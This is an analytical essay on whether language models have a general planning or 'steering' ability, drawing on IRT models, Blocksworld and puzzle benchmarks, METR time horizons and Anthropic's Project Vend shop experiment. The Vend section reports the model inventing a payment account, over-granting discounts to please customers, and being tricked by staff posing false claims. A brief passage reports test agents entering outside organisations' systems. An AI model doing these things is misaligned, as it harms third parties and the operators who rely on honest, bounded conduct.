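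Designers of educational tests have long distinguished abilities that can make up for each other from those that can't. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that a compensatory model adds a person's abilities together before calculating the chance of a correct answer. In a non-compensatory model, a person needs every ability to be high. A common version calculates a separate chance of success for each ability and multiplies the chances, as in *s* × *k*. The choice of model makes a big difference for people with uneven abilities. If someone has an ability of +3 on one scale and −2 on another, where 0 means an even chance on a typical question, the usual formulas give a 73% chance of success when the abilities are added and 11% when the chances are multiplied.

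Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted both kinds of model to language models' answers on 1,040 planning questions of eight types, such as which actions are allowed now and whether a certain situation can ever come about. A two-ability model that multiplies chances gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. The two-ability model that adds instead predicted new answers hardly better than a one-ability model. So within planning, strength in one ability did not make up for weakness in another, which is evidence against the strong version.

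Huang and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the weaker single-core view, because they found two abilities within planning. The ability to judge whether an action is possible and what it would change improved with larger models and longer reasoning, while the ability to work out which situations can be reached barely changed. The second ability seems to count as steering, since searching through possible routes is a large part of what Beth does with her map, though a defender of the single-core view could call it a supporting ability, a kind of bookkeeping. The main limitation is that Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 27 billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems, and larger models might behave differently.

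### Can defenders blame every failure on support?

If defenders of the single-core view can explain every failure by saying that a supporting ability was missing, no result could count against the view. This objection is serious because nobody has a complete list of supporting abilities.

Models sometimes fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that a failure can be excused if it comes from an auxiliary demand, which is one that makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. For example, a language model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet still assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Answering questions about grammar is a separate ability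 from keeping track of grammar, so the failure doesn't show that the model can't keep track of grammar.

Under this rule, a defender can blame support when a model misreads an invoice, because reading is independent of steering, but not when it fails to change a plan after a supplier drops out, because adjusting to obstacles is part of what steering means.

A defender should also name the missing support before anyone supplies it. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that shows why. One group of researchers found that language models could solve analogy puzzles made from strings of letters, and another group then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. The first group replied that scrambled alphabets require counting positions, which the models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Because they named a specific support, anyone can give a model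 the tool and see whether the failures disappear.

In the shop, an engineer could first test the model's memory separately from its decisions by asking it every day how many items are in stock. If it answers correctly, poor memory can't explain its bad decisions. If it answers wrongly, the single-core view predicts a large gain from giving it the ledger, and anyone defending that view should state the expected size before the experiment starts.

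When a repair fails, a defender can still say that another support must be missing, and as Candy Crush shows, this will sometimes be true. But each failure should still lower belief in a core. Suppose each repair has a 0.5 chance of changing nothing if there is a core, and is certain to change nothing if the skills are separate. After one failed repair, belief in a core drops from 0.5 to 0.33. After two it is 0.2, and after three it is 0.11. The view stays falsifiable as long as its defenders lower their belief in this way.

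Defenders of separate skills have a similar problem. Whenever a repair works, they can say the model must have learned that domain in training after all. So they too need to say in advance which domains they think a model never learned.

### What if the harness does the planning?

If the engineer's ledger included instructions such as "order forty cans today" as well as stock records, success would rise, but the ledger's programmer would have done part of the steering. A gain from 0.27 to 0.86 would then be weak evidence about the model's skill. The same could be true of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, because a specialised harness produced the higher one.

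Harnesses can certainly do this. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built a harness for a version of Battleship in which the player has 40 shots and can ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are. A basic program that kept an estimate of the ships' positions and fired at the most likely square won 50.0% of 54 games. Adding a planning program, which compared the value of each shot with the value of each question, raised the win rate to 74.1%. Neither version used a language model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, playing without the harness, won 77.8%.

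The evidence for the size of the gain is weaker than Jung and Son suggest. They describe the 95% confidence intervals for the two programs as not overlapping, but the intervals, 37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%, overlap slightly. Still, a score in the seventies wouldn't by itself show whether ordinary code or a model produced it.

Even a plain list of facts can contain much of the planning a task requires. When Huang and colleagues asked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model whether situations could arise, it answered 56.9% of the questions correctly, and 70.0% when given a complete, verified list of the possible situations. Filler text of the same length made no difference, and a misleading list made its answers much worse, so the list's content caused the gain. But producing that list required the search that the questions were meant to test. When the model had to write a program to produce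 the list itself, its accuracy fell to 35.4%.

One way to deal with the objection is to change one part of the harness and keep the rest fixed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) does this by removing the running plan that a model keeps and updates as it works, along with the plan's reminders and the tool for editing it. The model writes this plan itself, so a gain from it is partly the model's own work, unlike a gain from a plan that a person wrote.

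Testing whether a supplied plan helps a model requires a control that separates the effect of the plan's content from the effect of extra text. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave models customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. Some runs included a plan written for the task, and others included the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policies. The real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), mostly on the more complex tasks. In the runs with real plans, someone else had done part of the steering, but the models still had to carry out the plan.

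Another way is to run the harness with no model in it, as Jung and Son did, and count only what the model adds. Researchers can also keep one harness and swap the model. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), one coding harness solved 49.0% of its tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4, an improvement that came from the model because the harness was the same. GPT-4o's score on similar tasks ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, so comparing two models in different harnesses would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the harness.

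A ledger for the shop should therefore list only past events, never recommended actions. If the model's success then rises to 0.86, the harness objection becomes much weaker.

### People are uneven too

A chess champion may be very bad at running a business, which few people would take as proof that general ability doesn't exist. The champion has spent thousands of hours learning chess positions and very little time learning about customers and cash flow. In the model, *k* is high for chess and low for business, while *s* could be the same for both.

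Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention more extreme cases, such as people with significant cognitive disabilities who can name the day of the week for any date across several decades.

Across the whole population, though, people who score well on one kind of cognitive test tend to score well on the rest. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. About half the variance therefore comes from other sources, so a person with a high *g* can still have quite uneven scores.

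Chess players fit this picture. They outscore non-players by about half a standard deviation on tests of skills such as planning and reasoning, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chess player does better than about 69% of non-players. The difference doesn't show that chess improves planning in general, because good planners may be more likely to take up chess. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies that taught children chess or music, found smaller benefits in the better-designed ones, and concluded that training rarely improves skills very different from the one trained. This result doesn't rule out a general skill either, because chess lessons could build knowledge of chess without improving that skill.

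Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is a single ability. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of the idea, proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes this as his bonds model. For example, if each test used a random half of a thousand independent elements, two tests would share about 250 of their 500 elements, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. People who did well on one test would tend to do well on the other, even though there was no general ability behind their scores.

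Process-overlap theory, a more recent account, comes closer to *s* × *k*. As *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains, the theory holds that people use several general processes in most tasks, along with others that are specific to one kind of material, such as words or images. Strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another of the same kind, but nothing can make up for a weak general process. If language models worked this way, one weak general process could hold back a model in every task that relied on it, however good its other abilities were.

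The comparison with people has limits. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, argued that *g* shows only that human abilities are correlated, and its author added in the comments that AI systems need not have the same correlation. Experiments are easier on models than on people, though. An engineer can run the same model on the same shop a hundred times with and without the ledger, and the model starts fresh each time, while a person would remember and learn from earlier attempts.

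## Do failures on simple planning puzzles show that models cannot plan?

Planning puzzles require almost no knowledge of the world, and a short program can check every move. They should come closer to testing steering alone than running a shop does. In the *s* × *k* model, *k* should be near 1, so a low score should mean a low *s*. From 2022, researchers used results on such puzzles to argue that language models can't plan, but some of the failures have causes other than an inability to plan, and the newest models do far better.

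### A small Blocksworld problem

Blocksworld is a standard test in planning research, in which a hand moves lettered blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another, or unstack one from the block below it. It can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has something on top of it (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). Researchers have also used Blocksworld to measure how hard a model pursues a goal, which is a separate question from whether it can plan.

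Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

All three blocks have to move, and each move takes two actions, so no shorter plan exists. The order also matters, because a solver that tried to achieve "A on B" first would clear C away, put A on B, and then have to take A off again to move B.

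A checker keeps a list of facts, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". For each action in a plan, it checks the action's conditions, stops if any is false, and otherwise updates the facts. After the last action, it compares the facts with the goal. If a plan began with "pick up A", the checker would stop immediately because C is on A. A plan that ended after the fourth action would contain only legal steps but leave A on the table. Most researchers use a checker called VAL, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

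Researchers write the rules and each problem in PDDL, a formal planning language. Classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions, read the same files.

### PlanBench and the renamed puzzles

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced a set of planning tests in *PlanBench* (2022). They kept testing new models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the results up to September 2024 (LRM stands for large reasoning model). The best ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% and GPT-4o solved 35.5%, both without a worked example in the prompt.

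The researchers also wrote Mystery Blocksworld, a version with the same problems but different names for the actions and relations. Llama's score fell from 62.6% to 0.8%, and no ordinary model reached 5% even with an example in the prompt.

Renaming leaves the planning problem unchanged. The six-action plan above works whatever we call the actions, and a classical planner treats the names as arbitrary labels. If a model found its plans by working out what each action requires and changes, new names should have little effect on its performance. A collapse like Llama's suggests that the model relied on learned patterns about blocks and towers.

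Another possible explanation is that a model might be able to plan but have trouble keeping unfamiliar rules in mind. Familiar words make this easier, since anyone who reads "pick up" knows that the hand must be free without consulting the rules. Valmeekam and colleagues put a translation back to the ordinary names in the prompt, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the puzzles. So the lack of a translation does not fully explain GPT-4's failures, although it may also have been bad at using the one it was given.

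OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024, did much better than earlier models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. When the names were random strings, it still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had scored zero. In a second planning domain, it solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the renamed ones. These results suggest that about half of its success didn't depend on the familiar words.

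The o1-preview model was still fragile. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The researchers also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a condition that could not be met. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54.

o1-preview also cost much more than GPT-4, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer at almost no cost. It took about a quarter of a second per problem, compared with about 40 seconds for o1-preview.

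### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a more general criticism of reasoning models. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
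| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of blocks as one interleaved tower | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | About 30 blocks |

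They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 (a Chinese reasoning model) and OpenAI's o3-mini, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and a single wrong move counted as failure. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger puzzles every model's success rate fell to near zero. Around that point the reasoning models also started writing less before they answered, even though they had room to write more.

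The models' performance also varied across puzzles. Claude often made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong around the fourth move of the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models may have been trained on few of them.

The researchers then gave the models an algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi and another for Checker Jumping. The models failed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues see this as evidence of a deeper weakness in reasoning, but it means something different for steering. The Hanoi algorithm fixes every move, so a model that follows it has nothing left to plan, and a failure shows that the model didn't carry out the instructions accurately. The Checker Jumping algorithm helps less, because it works by trying moves and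 backing up when they fail, so the model still has to search.

### Which criticisms of the Apple study hold up?

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

One criticism is that the larger puzzles exceed models' output limits. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can write out the solution for up to about 12 disks. Fifteen disks would take 32,767 moves and more than 300,000 tokens. Apple's researchers accepted part of this criticism and removed sizes above 12 from their revised paper.

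But output limits can't explain the collapse at eight disks, because 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes before the limit and suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short. He cites outputs where a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50.

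Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the current position, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks. This is good evidence against the explanation, though it is based on only ten attempts per size. The short requests may also be harder than they look, because a solver that starts in the middle of a Hanoi solution has to work out which part of the stack it is moving.

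Lawsen correctly points out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and that Apple's researchers counted every attempt at those sizes as a failure. They dropped these sizes from their revised version and replied, also correctly, that models' performance already collapses at three pairs, which is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing using only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. When the boat is large, many sequences of crossings work. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few do, and a solver has to find one of them. So the number of pieces is a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires. (Apple's researchers didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the difference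 from their results may come from the model.)

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues object that this program is well known and that the models had probably seen it in training.

Both points seem partly right. The programs show that the models knew the method, so the collapse had some other cause. Finding out whether the models could have worked out the method themselves would take a puzzle with no familiar program. A system that reaches its outcome by writing a program has still steered successfully, so as a test of steering, banning programs mostly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without tools.

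### How well do newer models plan?

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition on 360 new problems they wrote, 45 in each of eight domains. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban, an elevator delivering passengers, and a team of planetary rovers. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and the longest plan that LAMA, a standard classical planner, found for one had 1,194 steps. They later added results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

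Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers also tested every problem with random strings in place of all the names, a change that doesn't affect a classical planner.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
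| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the blanket claim that language models can't plan. Random names reduced the number of problems solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26% for GPT-5, but only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often recognised a familiar puzzle despite the random names, for example identifying Sokoban from boxes pushed around a grid, but this doesn't explain its score. In the four of eight domains that it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random names and 141 with ordinary names.

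GPT-5 also improved on GPT-4.1 in all eight domains. Corrêa and colleagues think this probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. If so, a shared ability would explain the pattern well, although OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 on puzzles like these.

The profile is jagged even among planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and 44 of 45 about serving sandwiches, while the best classical planner solved 38 and 31. But Gemini solved 16 of 45 rover problems and 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, while the best classical planner solved 34 and 22. Corrêa and colleagues say that the models do particularly well in domains with repetitive actions.

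You can reach any Blocksworld goal without search by first putting every block on the table and then building up from the bottom, which takes at most four actions per block. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often did this. So a correct plan for hundreds of blocks is mainly evidence that a model can carry out a long procedure accurately.

Finding the shortest plan is usually harder. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, tested this with Gemini 3 Pro in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). In their main test, each goal block was in a different tower, and the solver had to dig the blocks out and stack them. The shortest plan then takes two actions for every block above a goal block, plus two for each goal block after the first. Three goal blocks with four blocks above each would take 2 × 12 + 2 × 2 = 28 actions.

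Gemini found shortest plans with more than 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners had difficulty at about 25. In a version that disguised the towers as an abstract graph, Gemini began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150.

Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in Bohnet and colleagues' main test but found the shortest plan for only 21%, although they describe its plans as almost perfectly optimal. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that digging out one affected the other, it still solved about 58% but found the shortest plan only 10% of the time. Its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Gemini seems to have learned a good procedure for the simple case and to use a worse one when the goals interact, which is when a planner most needs to look ahead.

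Comparisons with classical planners also depend on how the problems are chosen. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 large Blocksworld problems in a test, in about 102 seconds each, while Fast Downward solved 13 within its five-minute limit. The researchers had chosen these problems to strain classical planners, and Fast Downward had easily solved all 600 PlanBench problems.

Classical planners still use fewer computing resources than language models. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners run on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, and the researchers estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy.

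None of these comparisons includes late-2026 flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are a lower bound on what the best systems can do.

### What causes the failures?

A plan can fail for at least four reasons. In the *s* × *k* model, only poor search, meaning poor choices about which actions lead to the goal, is a failure of steering in the narrow sense. The others are failures of supporting abilities.

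The renamed puzzles isolate the effect of surface wording, because only the names change. Surface wording explains many of the failures of the ordinary models of 2024 but very few of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

**Losing track of the state.** A model that writes a plan without tools has to remember where everything is after each move. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small Qwen model that made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, then put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3 and continued with dozens of invalid moves.

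*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measures how common this is when models write out a search step by step. A program replayed 24,000 of these searches and found the first mistake in each failed one. Of the 5,318 first mistakes, 92% came when the model had to record whether a position was new or already visited, although such records made up 57% of the opportunities for error.

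Failures to keep track of a developing solution make up a much smaller share of errors on broader planning tasks with several requirements. They accounted for 5% to 11% of errors in *PlanningBench* (2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench and includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wrong calculations or assignments accounted for 61% to 84%, but that category covers arithmetic, scheduling and logical mistakes, so it doesn't show how many were failures of search.

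**Errors build up over long outputs.** If every token has the same chance *p* of being right, the probability of writing *T* tokens without a mistake is *p* to the power *T*. Lawsen gives the example of 10,000 tokens at 99.99% accuracy, which works out at about 37%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that a harness can remove this problem. The harness split a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves into single moves, had models vote on each one, and finished without an error. Because the harness did the splitting, the result is better evidence about reliability than about steering.

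Accumulated errors don't fully explain Apple's results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. If its success rate was 95% and the risk of error per move stayed the same, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 66% of the time (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66). Its actual success rate was near zero, so the risk per move must rise as disks are added. One plausible reason is that the model has more disks to keep track of.

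The clearest evidence that models are weak at search comes from experiments in which they get help with the other abilities a puzzle requires and still fail. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including GPT-5-Thinking on the 8-puzzle, the three-by-three version of the 15 puzzle. Some models lost track of the board and made illegal moves, and others went in loops. When the researchers listed the legal moves at every step and told the models not to repeat moves, their moves became legal but they kept looping.

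Even this evidence can be read another way, because a model can also loop when it fails to recognise a position it has already seen. The same bookkeeping error accounts for most first mistakes in the written-out searches. A model that is shown only the legal moves and its last move still has to keep track of the rest of its history.

In an experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents took turns moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi. They rarely broke the rules, but they moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal, and began to struggle with as few as four disks.

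*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) studied agents that choose one step at a time in fully predictable environments. They tended to make a short-sighted choice early on and rarely recovered from it. When the researchers added explicit lookahead, which compares whole sequences of actions, the agents recovered much more often. Lookahead is part of steering, so unlike the shop's ledger, it supplied some of the skill that the test was meant to measure. The gain suggests that the agents had lacked some of that skill.

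A related weakness appears when agents can check the current state but don't. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 problems, ten of them impossible. When the models wrote a complete plan in advance, the best setup solved 78% of the solvable problems. When they acted one step at a time, with a tool for checking the state, the best setup solved 40%.

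An agent could always have written its full plan before acting, so working step by step put it at no unavoidable disadvantage. But the agents changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most of the failed runs ended with an illegal action. Losing track of the state is partly a steering failure here, because the agent chooses when to check, and a good planner would check before a move that could end the run. This counts against the strong version of the single-core view, on which a good core makes up for weak supports. The models recognised impossible problems in fewer than 10% of attempts, but they included older and smaller models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and stronger ones might do better.

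The cause of the remaining failures is unclear for the strongest models with published scores. Corrêa and colleagues did not sort Gemini 3.1 Pro's 115 failures on the ordinary problems by cause. The model does worst relative to classical planners in the Sokoban and rovers domains, where plans can require hundreds of steps, so we can't tell from the scores whether it searched poorly or lost track of the state while writing a long plan without notes. Giving it a reliable record of the state in those two domains would help separate these causes.

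## Why do models that finish long software tasks fail at running a shop or learning a new game?

A model can write out a puzzle plan in a few minutes, and nothing happens during that time to invalidate it. Longer projects need more steering, because the agent has to notice problems and change course. The strongest evidence that language models can sustain this steering comes from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents complete tasks on their own.

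### How METR measures long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR uses over a hundred automatically checked tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each model gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

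The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task comes close to the definition of steering, because it is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

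Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress) describes the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. In other words, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are

(*h* / *t*)^β,

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time the length doubles, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If they fall by only a third, it is less than a tenth. So a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could have an 80% horizon of three hours or of just over one, depending on the slope. METR publishes both horizons and finds that they have grown at a similar pace.

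According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview has one of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, probably because it has too few tasks of that length to show where a model starts to fail. The Mythos figure is therefore a lower bound. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but said they were not robust, and Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to its tracker at the start of September. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

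*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the metric, attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This gives the single-core view some support, because adapting to mistakes is part of steering in any domain.

Results are uneven even among tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If small random errors were the main reason for failure, most tasks would have mixed results. The consistent failures suggest that some tasks need something GPT-5 lacked, perhaps a piece of knowledge or a skill for that kind of problem.

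METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and a new employee would have the background to do them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on the automatic check.

In the summer of 2026, agents under security testing entered outside organisations' systems while pursuing their task. The programmer Simon Willison mentions this episode alongside GPT-6 Astra's high scores on security tests. Developers train models heavily on security work, so the episode is weak evidence about whether steering skill is general.

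### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates horizons outside software, including for self-driving and for operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. Its data are less detailed and less robust than those behind the software estimates. It found similar exponential growth in the other domains but very different horizons. In a preliminary version of the analysis, the horizon for operating a computer was about a hundred times shorter than the horizons for software, mathematics contests and scientific knowledge. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

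Epoch AI cites OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as changing a setting. People scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Those systems' 50% horizon on this kind of work was probably under two minutes.

On the single-core view, the gap between software tasks and shops or games comes from supporting abilities, because an agent that can't find a button may still have chosen what to do next. A large part of the gap also comes from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Such a task takes days only because people read slowly, and it requires hardly any steering. Horizons in human time mix how hard a task is to steer through with how slowly people do it, so differences between domains are poor evidence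 for separate steering skills.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model, which the staff called Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

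Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, emailed wholesalers and talked to customers in Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon's staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the model, acted as the wholesalers. The shop's full history would have been too long for the model to read, so the harness gave it tools for taking notes.

Claudius lost money running the shop, although it found suppliers for unusual requests and started a pre-order service when an employee suggested one. The table sorts its mistakes into failures of steering and failures of support.

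| What Claudius did | Steering or support? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist | Support | It made up a fact. A fixed record of the account would prevent this. |
| Quoted prices for tungsten cubes without research and sold them below cost | Mostly steering | It had a search tool and didn't use it, though it also couldn't always see what it had paid. |
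| Did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online | Steering | It knew what the customer would pay and could have looked up the cost. |
| Kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a fridge where staff could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out | Steering | It had the information and didn't change its plan. |
| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Unclear | It may have lost track of its decision, or it may have been aiming to please its customers. |
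| Promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer | Support | It lost track of what it was. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. |

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, some of the losses came from steering toward happy customers instead of profit. That target can explain the discounts but not the missed soft drink sale, because a skilled system trying to please customers would have ordered the drink, which would also have earned $85.

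### What improved the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) covers the next months. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got a database of customers and orders, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that always showed the cost of each item. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and Anthropic opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

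Anthropic seems to have supplied missing support, but it changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The inventory only records past events, but Anthropic counts a forced procedure among the most effective changes. Claudius had to check both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. A good shopkeeper would check without being told to, so Anthropic's staff supplied part of the steering.

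They also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite its manager. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had the same weaknesses.

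The remaining failures had different causes. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, a kind of contract US law has banned since 1958. Few human shopkeepers would know that, so this was a failure of domain knowledge. When a staff member reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment. This was a failure of steering, because nobody knew who the thieves were and the plan could not work. Claudius also accepted, without evidence, a claim that a whole department had voted for a new boss. Anthropic's staff were trying to trick it, which made the test harder than ordinary shopkeeping.

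Anthropic hadn't trained any of these models specifically to run a shop, so their improvement at it fits the single-core view, although the new tools and instructions weaken this evidence.

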